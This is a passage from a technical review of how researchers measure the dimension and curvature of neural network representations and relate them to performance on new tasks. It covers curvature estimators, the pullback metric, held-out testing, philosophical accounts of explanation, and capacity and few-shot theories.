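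They pass these images through the network and record the representations at one layer. Principal component analysis of this small cloud supplies the tangent space, which consists of the first *d* principal directions. For *d* they use the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension at that layer, computed from the original dataset. The other *D* − *d* directions are the normal directions, into which the manifold can bend. For each of these they fit the height *f* by least squares:

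*f*(*x* + Δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *b*ᵀΔ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ,

where Δ is a displacement within the tangent space, *b* is the slope and *H* is the Hessian. Each Hessian has *d* eigenvalues, so one image yields *d*(*D* − *d*) principal curvatures. Kaufman and Azencot average their absolute values. Without this step, opposite bends, such as those of a saddle, would cancel.

They tested their program on spheres and ellipsoids, whose curvature is known, and the error fell quickly towards zero as they added points. However, these surfaces had only two dimensions. For a real network, ResNet18, they could check only that the estimates had levelled off by 1,024 near-copies, which doesn't rule out bias.

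### Errors in the fitted patch

Second derivatives are hard to estimate because a curved surface stays close to its tangent plane over short distances. At distance *h*, a surface of curvature κ rises only about ½κ*h*² above the plane. With κ = 1 and *h* = 0.1, the rise is 0.005, so an error of 0.005 in the height can double the estimated curvature. Using more distant points reduces the effect of this error, but the second-order formula is less accurate there.

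The number of unknowns also grows quickly with dimension, because each fit has *d* slopes and *d*(*d* + 1)/2 distinct second derivatives. When *d* is 44 or more, there are more than 1,024 unknowns, so the near-copies cannot determine a unique answer. At *d* = 100, near the peak of Ansuini and colleagues' estimates, a fit would have 5,150 unknowns.

Noise can bias a curvature estimate even after averaging over many points. Chen and colleagues studied a related method, which estimates the tangent planes at two nearby points and divides the tilt between the planes by the distance between the points. In high dimensions, a random error in a plane's orientation is usually almost perpendicular to the true tilt, so it makes the total tilt larger. For example, a true tilt of 5° and a perpendicular error of 10° combine to about 11°. In simulations with noisy points on spheres of 3, 5 and 10 dimensions,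 all with a true curvature of 1, the bias grew with the dimension. Chen and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions such an estimate may have almost no chance of being close to the true value. They derived a correction and tested it on spheres of up to 12 dimensions, but it covers only shapes with a single normal direction, whereas a representation with intrinsic dimension 20 in a layer of 512 units has 492 normal directions.

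Curvature-aware manifold learning also needs an accurate estimate of the intrinsic dimension, *d*. If the points lie on an arc of a circle but a researcher sets *d* to two instead of one, the method treats the plane containing the arc as the tangent space and finds no curvature. Kaufman and Azencot tested how much such errors matter by repeating their analysis of one network with three dimension estimators. The estimated dimensions differed considerably, but the profile of curvature across layers stayed much the same. This is reassuring, although two of the three estimators, TwoNN and maximum likelihood, both tend to underestimate high dimensions.

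A more basic limitation is that the near-copies vary an image in only a few ways. Deleting faint detail from a photograph of a cat doesn't change the cat's pose or the lighting. Each near-copy is the original minus some of the same ten patterns, so in pixel space the near-copies are the corners of a flat, ten-dimensional box. Any curvature at a later layer must come from the network bending that box, and the method cannot detect curvature in the data themselves. Kaufman and Azencot's estimate for the input to ResNet18 was indeed close to zero (0.00016). If the TwoNN estimate is above ten, some of the supposed tangent directions exist only because the network has bent the box.

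Kaufman and Azencot also tried rotating, shearing and shifting each image, which explores other directions. But the resulting points were farther apart, and when they made the changes smaller, the curvature algorithm failed.

### The turning angle of a path

For videos and text, researchers often measure the curvature of a path instead of a surface. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, treat each frame of a video as a point and draw a step from each frame to the next. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are successive steps, the turning angle is

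θ = arccos( *v*₁·*v*₂ / (|*v*₁| |*v*₂|) ).

A path through the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) has steps (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2 and the path turns by 45°. This angle ranges from 0° for a straight path to 180° for a path that doubles back on itself.

Hénaff and colleagues average the angles over a clip. One six-frame clip had an average angle of 83° in pixel space and 19° in the responses of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. When they projected the pixel path onto its first two principal components, its average angle fell to 34°, so a two-dimensional plot can make a path look much straighter than it is.

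Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, apply the same formula to the representations of successive tokens at one layer. They subtract the average angle at that layer from the average at the first layer, and call the difference straightening. They take straightening in some tasks as "suggesting a flattening of representational manifolds", but this does not follow from the angles alone, because a path can straighten while the surface it lies on stays as curved as before. A path can turn because the surface bends or because the path turns within the surface, like a winding road on a plain. Liu and Tsai show that, for a smooth path on a surface, the square of the path's curvature is the sum of the squares of these two contributions.

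The turning angle also depends on the spacing of the points. Someone who walks around a circle in 12 equal steps turns 30° after each step. With 24 steps around the same circle, each turn is 15°. True curvature is the change in direction per unit of length, but the turning angle does not account for length.

Hénaff and colleagues compared video clips at two frame rates, one double the other, and found that the angles in pixel space were largely the same. If the paths were smooth, doubling the frame rate would have roughly halved the angles. The paths of these videos must therefore be jagged at the spacing of the frames, so the angle does not approximate the curvature of a smooth curve. The same check is impossible for text, because there are no points to sample between one token and the next.

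Measured angles also need a baseline for comparison. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a path made of random steps turns by about 90° each time. A sequence of unrelated random *points* turns by about 120°, because each step heads towards a random point and the next heads away from it. An average of 100° may therefore be straighter than chance, depending on which baseline applies. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) tracks each word's path from layer to layer and compares it with 1,000 artificial paths built from random directions.

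### Stretching and the pullback metric

A layer's Jacobian *J* is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each input coordinate. If the input moves by a small step *dx*, the representation moves by *J dx*, and the squared length of this movement is *dx*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*J dx*. The matrix *g* = *J*ᵀ*J*, called the pullback metric, therefore determines how far any small step in the input moves the representation. Researchers can compute it from the network's formulas without neighbouring data points.

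Suppose a unit computes tanh(5*x*), and the boundary between two classes is at *x* = 0. The slope is 5 at the boundary and about 0.0009 at *x* = 1, so the unit stretches small differences in input fivefold near the boundary and shrinks them more than a thousandfold near *x* = 1. With several inputs, a layer magnifies small areas or volumes by a factor of √det *g*.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, tracked this factor during training. In small networks that learned to separate points on either side of a wavy line, the magnification had no clear relation to the line before training but peaked close to it afterwards. For handwritten digits, they gradually blended one test image into another and found the greatest magnification near the middle, where the predicted digit changed.

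They found the same pattern in ResNet-34, a deeper classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the contrast increased with depth. The network has 3,072 inputs and 512 units in its last hidden layer, so at least 2,560 input directions have no first-order effect on that layer. This makes det *g* zero, so they used the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of *g* instead.

The network also magnified areas near incorrect boundaries. High magnification therefore indicates where a network places a boundary between classes, but not whether that boundary is correct. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether magnification improves performance on new data, and point out that it could make a network too sensitive to small changes in its input.

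The evidence comes mostly from blends of two or three images, which do not look like real photographs. A partial check used artificially generated ambiguous digits, and magnification was higher on average for these than for clear ones. The pattern also depends on the training method. Of two methods that train without labels, Barlow Twins produced the pattern at the boundaries of a linear probe, but SimCLR showed no clear pattern.

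The pullback metric also determines intrinsic curvature, through how *g* varies from place to place. A layer that triples every width has the same *g* everywhere, so it stretches a flat sheet without curving it. Computing curvature is much harder than computing magnification. For *n* inputs, the full description of curvature has *n*²(*n*² − 1)/12 independent components, or about 31 billion for a digit image of 784 pixels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues attempted the computation only for their two-dimensional tasks. They also withdrew curvature results from an earlier version of the paper because the standard software method for derivatives had consistently overestimated the curvature. Their magnification results were unaffected.

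A network built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is linear within each of many small regions, so *g* is constant and the curvature is zero there. The network bends only at the boundaries between regions, where the derivatives needed to calculate curvature do not exist.

High magnification and high curvature can occur in different places. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained a small network on inputs described by two angles, each split into halves. The hidden layer stretched the inputs near the boundaries between the halves. But its intrinsic curvature grew without limit near the centres of the halves, where the network had folded each circle of inputs almost flat.

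### Why curvature values differ between papers

Even papers that study paths use different formulas. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) replaces the angle with the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, between a word's steps from layer to layer. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each token the average of three earlier angles. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) uses Menger curvature, which is 1/*R* for the circle of radius *R* through three successive points, and so depends on distances as well as the angle. Hosseini and colleagues also report Menger curvature, but first rescale every step to length one. For the three points in the worked example, these formulas give four different values:

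| Measure | Value | Value if all coordinates double |
|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | 45° | 45° |
| Cosine distance between steps | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Menger curvature | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Menger curvature, steps rescaled to length one | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Principal curvatures also halve when all activations double, even though a linear readout can offset the doubling. Kaufman and Azencot's average depends on the width of the layer as well. A circle of radius one in a plane has one normal direction and an average curvature of 1. In a space of 1,001 dimensions, the same circle has 1,000 normal directions but bends into only one of them, so the average is 0.001. This dependence on width may explain part of the sharp rise in curvature that Kaufman and Azencot found at the output of ResNet18, because the output has ten units and the layer before it has 512.

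Curvature estimates differ most between the three approaches. Suppose a layer rolls a flat sheet into a cylinder of radius *r* without stretching it. The mean absolute principal curvature is then 1/(2*r*). The turning angle is zero for a path along the cylinder's axis and positive for a path around it. The pullback metric is the same as the flat sheet's, so the intrinsic curvature is zero.

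## What a held-out test must show before geometry counts as explanation

Estimates of dimension and curvature depend on the estimator, the number of neighbours and the units, so a researcher can compute many different numbers from one network. Some will correlate with performance by chance, and others because a third factor, such as the length of training, affects both. Five increasingly strong tests help distinguish these cases from a real connection.

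1. *Description.* The measure captures a stated property of the representations, and gives similar values on fresh samples of the same data.
2. *Correlation.* The measure rises or falls with performance across the models at hand.
3. *New models.* The researcher fixes the measure, then uses it to forecast the performance of held-out models, which played no part in choosing it.
4. *New tasks.* The forecasts also work for held-out tasks, and are better than forecasts from cheap baselines such as test accuracy or model size.
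5. *Intervention.* When someone changes the geometry, performance changes as predicted.

### Chance correlations

Suppose a researcher has 14 trained models, as many as Ansuini and colleagues studied, and a measure unrelated to the models' accuracy. The correlation between the measure and accuracy will rarely be exactly zero. For data that follow a bell curve, it will be stronger than 0.53, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and the researcher would call that result statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent standard.

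Now suppose the researcher tries 20 independent measures, all of them useless. Each has a 95 per cent chance of staying within the limit, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. That leaves about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to work. A researcher can easily reach 20 without noticing, by testing five measures at four layers. Measures computed from the same activations are not independent, which makes a false success somewhat less likely, but the risk is still a problem.

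One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 20. This raises the required correlation to about 0.74, but with only 14 models it would also reject many real relationships. A better remedy is the new-model test, in which the researcher picks the best of the 20 measures on the first 14 models, then computes only that one on 14 new models. A useless measure now has a 5 per cent chance of passing, or 2.5 per cent if the correlation must also have the same sign as before. This protection disappears if the researcher tries the runner-up whenever the winner fails, which is why one competition hid its test models and datasets from the entrants.

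Held-out models must also differ enough from the original ones. Retraining the same design from a new random starting point produces a similar model, so success on it is weak evidence about other designs. Similarly, 14 models from two families provide less evidence than 14 unrelated designs, because one family may have both lower dimension and higher accuracy for unconnected reasons.

### New tasks and cheap baselines

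Tasks have to be counted separately from models. A study of 100 models on one new dataset covers only one new task, so a peculiarity of that dataset could produce the whole result.

A geometric forecast should also improve on predictions made from simpler measures. Ordinary test accuracy takes very little computation, and Chou and colleagues include it among their baselines, along with the average confidence of the network's predictions, the sparsity of its activations and the typical distance between representations. If a geometric measure predicts performance on new tasks only because it correlates with test accuracy, it fails the new-task test.

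Testing the model on a few labelled examples from the new task is often the hardest baseline to beat. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, an estimate from 50 labelled examples will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. A geometric forecast with larger errors is less useful than labelling 50 examples. Geometry is therefore most valuable when nobody has labels for the new task or knows yet what the task will be.

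### Can a forecast be an explanation?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a successful prediction explains anything. Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* discusses a case from Galileo. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45°, and Galileo derived this from laws of motion. He also derived from them that shots at equal angles above and below 45° travel equally far, which perhaps nobody had observed.

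For Hempel, an explanation of this kind is an argument in which general laws and particular facts together imply the event. The same argument made before the event is a prediction. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in what people know when they make the argument.

On this view, every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel defended the first claim but left the second open. One possible counterexample he discussed is Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can forecast a fever, but the spots don't cause the fever. Hempel did not consider this example decisive, because injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce spots without the full disease. In that case, there would be no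 strict law that measles follows the spots.

The barometer raises the same difficulty. Papineau (1978) observes that, under suitable conditions, rain follows when a barometer falls, provided that nobody has fiddled with it. But an earlier drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how an experimenter could show this by setting the dial with a randomising device, so that its position no longer depends on the pressure. The correlation between the dial and storms would then disappear, whereas it would remain if the dial caused storms.

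Even an exact derivation may fail to explain its result. In a well-known example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the length of a flagpole's shadow can be calculated from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. The same laws can be used to calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole has that height. For the same reason, a formula linking dimension to accuracy would not by itself show that dimension explains accuracy.

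In statistics, Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates explanatory modelling, which tests causal hypotheses, from predictive modelling, which aims at accurate forecasts of new observations. The two can favour different models. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of three parts:

irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias comes from using the wrong formula, and estimation variance comes from fitting a formula to a limited sample. Suppose the correct formula has a bias of 0 but an estimation variance of 9, because it has many unknown quantities and must be fitted to only a few networks. A straight line might have a bias of 2 and an estimation variance of 1. Ignoring noise, which is the same for both, expected squared error is the squared bias plus the estimation variance. That is 9 for the correct formula and 4 + 1 = 5 for the straight line, so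 the straight line would do better on a held-out test despite being the wrong formula.

Shmueli also warns that a model with explanatory power may predict poorly, so the five tests do not form a strict hierarchy. Changing the geometry might reliably change performance, but the effect might be too small to help predict performance across networks that also differ in other ways.

In Shmueli's account, forecasting still has scientific value because it lets researchers compare rival theories on the same data and gives a benchmark for how predictable something is. If a theory of geometry forecasts accuracy much worse than the best available method of any kind, the theory is probably missing something important.

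### The same function with a different geometry

An engineer can change a network's geometry without changing its behaviour. If a hidden layer has two ReLU units whose activations are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, its participation ratio is (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2.

Now multiply one unit's incoming weights, and any constant added to its sum, by ten. ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, so the unit's activation becomes exactly ten times as large and its variance rises to 100. The participation ratio falls to

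(100 + 1)²/(100² + 1²) = 10,201/10,001 ≈ 1.02.

Finally, dividing the unit's outgoing weights by ten gives the next layer the same sums as before, so the network gives the same output for every input, including inputs from novel tasks.

The participation ratio has almost halved, but the network's behaviour has not changed, so the ratio alone cannot determine behaviour. It can still correlate with performance if training tends to produce certain scales together with certain functions. Forecasts based on that correlation may be reliable for networks trained in similar ways, as long as nobody changes the scales after training.

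Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. These networks compute *W*₂*W*₁*x* from an input *x*, with hidden representation *W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, can rotate and stretch the hidden representations, but the output stays the same because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*.

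They derived formulas for all the weights that achieve the lowest training error, and found that many of these give almost arbitrary representations. In one network that placed items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. They then took a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits and adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

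In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, minimising the error on a second dataset does not require the representations of the original training data to take any particular form, so an observer who sees only those representations learns nothing about that error.

This result concerns the network's own outputs and doesn't directly apply to new classes with a newly trained readout. A linear probe takes the hidden layer's activations as input, so it can compensate for stretching in them but cannot recover information the layer has discarded.

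Noise in the weights, by contrast, constrains the geometry. If an outgoing weight is off by 0.01, the output is off by 0.01 times the unit's activation, so the tenfold stretch makes the output ten times as sensitive to that weight. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least affected by such noise all share the same pattern of similarities between training inputs, which reflects the task. They suggest that training methods that favour small weights may push networks towards these solutions. Geometry and function could then be related in ordinary networks, even though many other combinations of the two would fit the training data equally well.

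### Important features that carry little variance

Braun and colleagues chose their strange representations deliberately, but ordinary training can also produce misleading representations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe an earlier experiment with a network trained to output two features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly non-linear function). The network learned both perfectly, including on held-out inputs. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

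Measures weighted by variance can therefore miss half of what such a network does. Suppose one direction carries 50 per cent of the variance and represents the easy feature, another carries 5 per cent and represents the hard one, and 45 others carry 1 per cent each. The participation ratio is 3.9. Erasing the hard feature's direction would lower the ratio only to 3.5, even though the network could no longer output that feature.

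Comparisons between networks had the same bias. By a standard measure of similarity, a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways, which spread the feature's variance over different directions.

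Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because a measure that counted all directions equally would mostly describe noise. Only two directions in that layer can affect the two outputs, and many of the others are noise. The important directions are the ones the network uses, and a researcher cannot identify them from the shape of the cloud.

Lampinen and colleagues also give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a method for computing with encrypted data without decrypting them. At every step the numbers look scrambled to anyone without the key, yet the final answer decrypts correctly. Nothing suggests that trained networks work this way, but the example proves that a system can compute something reliably without representing it in any form that ordinary analysis would detect.

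### What counts as changing the geometry

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, defends an account of explanation under which a barometer reading does not explain a storm. On this account, a successful explanation must show how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, using generalisations that still hold under certain changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes this as answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For geometry, one such question is how accuracy on a new task would change if someone raised a layer's dimension from 10 to 20.

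A relation can explain behaviour without holding everywhere. Hooke's law relates a spring's force to how far it is stretched. The law fails when the spring is stretched too far, but it still explains the force within its range. Similarly, a relation between dimension and accuracy could be explanatory even if it held only for moderate changes in one family of image classifiers. Hempel's requirement that explanations use strict or statistical laws is harder to meet.

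An experiment that changes the geometry is not a suitable intervention if it also affects performance by another route. For example, a researcher can add a penalty during training that lowers the dimension of a layer, but the penalty may also change how fast the network learns, how large its weights become and how well it fits the training data. If performance on new tasks then improves, any of these changes could be the reason.

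Many different changes can have the same effect on a summary such as the participation ratio. In the two-unit example, stretching one axis and compensating in the next layer brings the ratio close to 1 and leaves every output unchanged. Setting one unit to zero brings it to exactly 1 and destroys information. The effect of lowering the ratio therefore depends on how it is lowered, which a researcher has to specify. The claim that the participation ratio itself matters would be more convincing if several ways of changing it had the same effect on performance.

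Lampinen and colleagues add that even a successful intervention can leave the explanation incomplete. Researchers usually choose what to change with methods such as principal component analysis, so they may never test features that carry little variance. A strong change to one feature can also mask another's contribution, making the first look like the only cause.

### Markers without mechanisms

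Chou and colleagues argue that forecasting should not have to wait for explanation. A marker such as cholesterol can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism, and can then help researchers look for causes. Mechanistic interpretability starts from the mechanism instead, trying to reverse-engineer the features and circuits inside a network. Chou and colleagues doubt that it can yet provide concrete warnings about real models, and point out that more than one mechanistic account may fit the same network.

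Their argument is persuasive for choosing between finished models. An engineer comparing two sets of published weights needs a reliable marker but doesn't need to know why it works, so a marker that has passed the new-model and new-task tests would be enough.

Their other medical example illustrates instead that an intervention can work before anyone knows the mechanism. Doctors treated depression with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors decades before anyone fully understood the role of serotonin in mood. These drugs are treatments, not markers, and the evidence for a treatment comes from giving it to patients and seeing whether they improve. Similarly, a geometric measure could pass the intervention test even if no one had a complete account of the network's circuits.

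This distinction affects how people can use a marker. Chou and colleagues leave causal mechanisms and interventions to future work, and suggest that their findings might inspire rules for selecting models and "geometry-aware regularization", which means training networks towards a desired geometry. A selection rule can rely on a correlation as long as the candidate models resemble those in which researchers tested the correlation. Regularisation changes the marker directly, and training might produce the desired geometry by rescaling a few units, as in the two-unit example, without improving performance on any new task.

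## Theory that derives performance on new tasks from geometry

Several groups have derived formulas for performance in terms of geometric quantities, rather than looking for correlations between the two. To do this, they choose a simple readout and make assumptions about the representations. They can then use the formula to predict how performance should change if one quantity changes and the others stay fixed. This prediction may be wrong if the assumptions don't hold, so it matters whether researchers have tested the formula on real networks.

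### How many neurons it takes to separate the classes

The oldest of these theories concerns capacity, the number of classes that a layer can keep apart. In 2018 Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky took an existing theory of how many single points a linear classifier can separate and replaced each point with an object manifold. They defined manifold capacity as the critical number of linearly separable classes per neuron, this literature's word for a unit (Chung and Abbott, 2021, *Neural population geometry*). Each task divides the classes into two groups at random, so a new grouping of the same classes is a new task. For example, cats and lorries might go in one group and dogs and ships in the other, and a flat boundary must then put every photograph on the correct side.

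For any grouping, the best boundary rests against at most one point from each class, its anchor point. When the grouping changes, or the other classes move, the boundary rests against a different point. The theory's dimension *D* measures how many directions a class's anchor points spread over. Its radius *R* measures how far they spread relative to the distances between class centres, and Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe it as a noise-to-signal ratio. For classes that extend in many dimensions, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the capacity as approximately

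(1 + *R*^(−2)) / *D*.

The original derivation used models with infinitely many neurons and infinitely many classes, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, developed a version for a fixed set of measured classes, known as GLUE. Suppose someone projects the representations onto a few randomly chosen directions, much as a lamp casts the shadow of a solid object on a wall. The fewer the directions, the more likely the classes are to run together. The critical number of neurons, *N*, is the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary still separates the classes with a probability of at least one half. Chou and colleagues express it as

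*N* = *P* · *D* / ( Ψ (1 + *R*^(−2)) ),

where *P* is the number of classes and Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1. Capacity is *P*/*N*, so without Ψ this is the older formula again. A small *N* means that the classes are easy to separate.

For one published set of weights for MobileNet, an image classifier, Chou and colleagues measured *D* = 13.07 and Ψ = 0.956 on ImageNet classes. With two classes and, for illustration, *R* = 1,

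*N* = 2 × 13.07 / (0.956 × 2) ≈ 13.7.

About 14 random directions would therefore be enough to keep the two classes apart more than half the time. If the radius were 0.5, the factor 1 + *R*^(−2) would rise from 2 to 5 and *N* would fall to about 5.5.

The utility Ψ falls to zero as classes collapse to points. This offsets *R*^(−2), which grows without limit as the radius shrinks towards zero. If Ψ stayed fixed, the formula would imply that almost no neurons are needed, though even single points take some neurons to separate. Chou and colleagues interpret a low Ψ as inefficient compression, meaning that the network has compressed its classes more than separating them required.

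Both versions assume a linear readout and average over many tasks or projections. The older one also assumes the classes have unrelated positions and orientations, but the centres of real image classes are strongly correlated, particularly in early layers. Researchers deal with this by projecting out the directions the centres share.

Researchers have applied the older theory to AlexNet, VGG and ResNet after training on ImageNet. Capacity rose from layer to layer as dimension and radius fell, with the steepest changes in the last layers. But Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky acknowledge that capacity does not directly measure accuracy on unseen photographs of the same classes. They use the margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest points, as a proxy for that accuracy. The margin grew about sevenfold between the pixels and ResNet's last feature layer. Capacity and margin both describe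 only the classes included in the analysis.

### Learning a new class from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for performance on new classes. They tested ResNet50, a classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 1,000 other classes that were not in its training data, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of new classes, they averaged the representations of a few example photographs from each class into a prototype, then assigned each test photograph to the class with the nearer prototype. This is a linear readout because the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the prototypes.

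Average accuracy was 98.6 per cent with five examples per class and 92.0 per cent with one. Chance is 50 per cent because each test is a choice between two classes. With five examples, the same procedure reached only 56 per cent on an untrained ResNet50 and 66 per cent on raw pixels.

The theory treats each class as an ellipsoid in many dimensions. For a test photograph from class 1, with class 2 as the alternative and *m* examples of each, the error is the area under a standard bell curve beyond the signal-to-noise ratio

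SNR = ½ · [ *S* + (*R*₂²/*R*₁² − 1)/*m* ] / √( 1/(*D*₁*m*) + *O*₂/*m* + *O*₁ ).

A ratio of 0 gives an error of 50 per cent, 1 gives 16 per cent and 2 gives 2.3 per cent. Four geometric properties determine the ratio:

- *Signal*, *S*, is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by *R*₁², the mean squared distance of class 1's points from their own centre.
- *Bias*, *R*₂²/*R*₁² − 1, is negative when class 1 is the more spread out of the two, and then raises the error on its photographs.
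- *Dimension*, *D*₁, is the participation ratio of class 1.
- *Overlap*, *O*₁ and *O*₂, measures how much each class varies along the line that joins the centres. For classes of equal size, if 1 per cent of a class's variance lies along that line, its overlap is 0.01 × *S*.

The table shows the effect of dimension, overlap and the number of examples for two classes of equal size with a signal of 0.4.

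| Dimension | Examples per class | Overlap of each class | SNR | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 25 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.004 | 3.1 | 0.1% |

When there is no bias or overlap, dimension and the number of examples matter only through their product, so quadrupling the dimension helps as much as quadrupling the examples. Both reduce the same kind of noise. A single example and the test photograph each deviate randomly from their class centres. In few dimensions, these deviations often point in similar or opposite directions, which makes the distance between the example and the photograph unreliable. In many dimensions, the deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the distance hardly varies from one photograph to the next.

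Overlap limits accuracy no matter how many examples are used. Even when the prototypes are exactly at the class centres, some photographs fall on the wrong side of the halfway surface because their class varies in that direction. A better linear classifier could avoid this by tilting the boundary, but a prototype readout uses only the averages. Sorscher and colleagues found that the usual alternatives did no better with so few examples.

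The bias term explains some lopsided errors. In a choice between two flowers, ResNet50's representations gave 87 per cent accuracy on photographs of prairie gentian and 44 per cent on photographs of plumbago, which is worse than guessing.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula by measuring the four properties for each pair of new classes and comparing the predicted error with the measured one. The two were close in their plots, even though real classes are surely not ellipsoids. The formula also fitted recordings from 168 neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports an independent test of the same four properties with human brain scans. Using a network trained to imitate those scans, they examined about a million pairs of classes, and again the geometry closely determined the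 error. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) reports a similar match when the classes are abstract rules that a network did not see in training.

This is strong evidence that the formula identifies the properties that matter for a prototype readout. It gives less support for using the formula to forecast performance, because the four properties have to be measured on the new classes. That takes many labelled photographs of coatis and numbats, which could be used to test the readout directly. Forecasting performance before the new data arrive would require assuming that new classes resemble old ones. In ResNet50 they largely did, though the new classes had slightly lower signal and slightly higher overlap.

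Accuracy on the original 1,000 classes is a baseline that is easy to compute. Across a range of network designs, it correlated with accuracy on the new classes at *r* = 0.92.

Under this formula, rescaling a unit also matters, because a prototype readout cannot compensate for it as the next layer or a linear probe can. The readout relies on distances, and a unit scaled up tenfold dominates them. The participation ratio therefore matters for learning from a few examples with a prototype readout.

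*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) extends the analysis of prototypes to classification among many classes in vision, audio and language models. In this setting, accuracy depends on how strongly a representation aligns with the centre of its own class and how weakly it aligns with the centres of other classes. The theory tracks the accuracy of standard linear classifiers as well as prototype classifiers.

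### Tasks that share latent variables

Capacity and the few-shot formula concern discrete classes. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) considers inputs that vary continuously. A picture of a simple shape, for example, has a position, an angle and a size. These are latent variables, numbers that describe the input but do not appear in it directly. Each task divides the space of latent variables in two with a flat boundary, so "large or small" and "left or right" are different tasks on the same pictures.

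The readout again uses averages. It adds up the representations of the training examples, each with a sign for its label, and uses the result as its weights. With equal numbers of examples on each side, these weights point from one group's average to the other's. For *p* examples, the error averaged over all possible tasks is

*E* = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2*p* *c*² PR) + 1/*f* + 1/*s* − 1 ).

The correlation *c* measures how strongly individual units covary with the latent variables. PR is the participation ratio of the whole cloud, not of one class as in the few-shot formula. Signal–signal factorisation, *f*, cannot exceed 1 and is high when the layer represents different latent variables along separate directions with suitable shares of variance. Signal–noise factorisation, *s*, is high when variation unrelated to the latent variables lies outside those directions. Raising any of the four lowers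 the error.

Suppose a layer copies ten independent, equally variable latent variables without noise. Then *c* = 0.1, PR = 10, *f* = 1 and 1/*s* = 0. The error is about 12 per cent after 100 examples and 4 per cent after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as examples are added. If instead *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 4, the terms without *p* add up to 0.5, and the error cannot fall below about 20 per cent. Correlation and dimension therefore matter most when examples are scarce, and the two factorisation terms matter most when examples are plentiful.

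The error depends on the correlation *c* and the dimension PR only through the product *c*²PR, so halving the correlation and quadrupling the dimension leaves the error unchanged. In small networks that Wakhloo and colleagues trained, each ReLU step similarly raised the dimension sharply and lowered the correlation but barely changed the error, so dimension alone would have been a poor guide to performance.

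The proof assumes that representations and latent variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and that there are many neurons, latent variables and examples. In simulations, Wakhloo and colleagues (2024, preprint) found that the formula remained accurate with 80 neurons, 40 latent variables and few examples. Its predictions also matched the errors of the small trained networks on tasks they had not been trained for.

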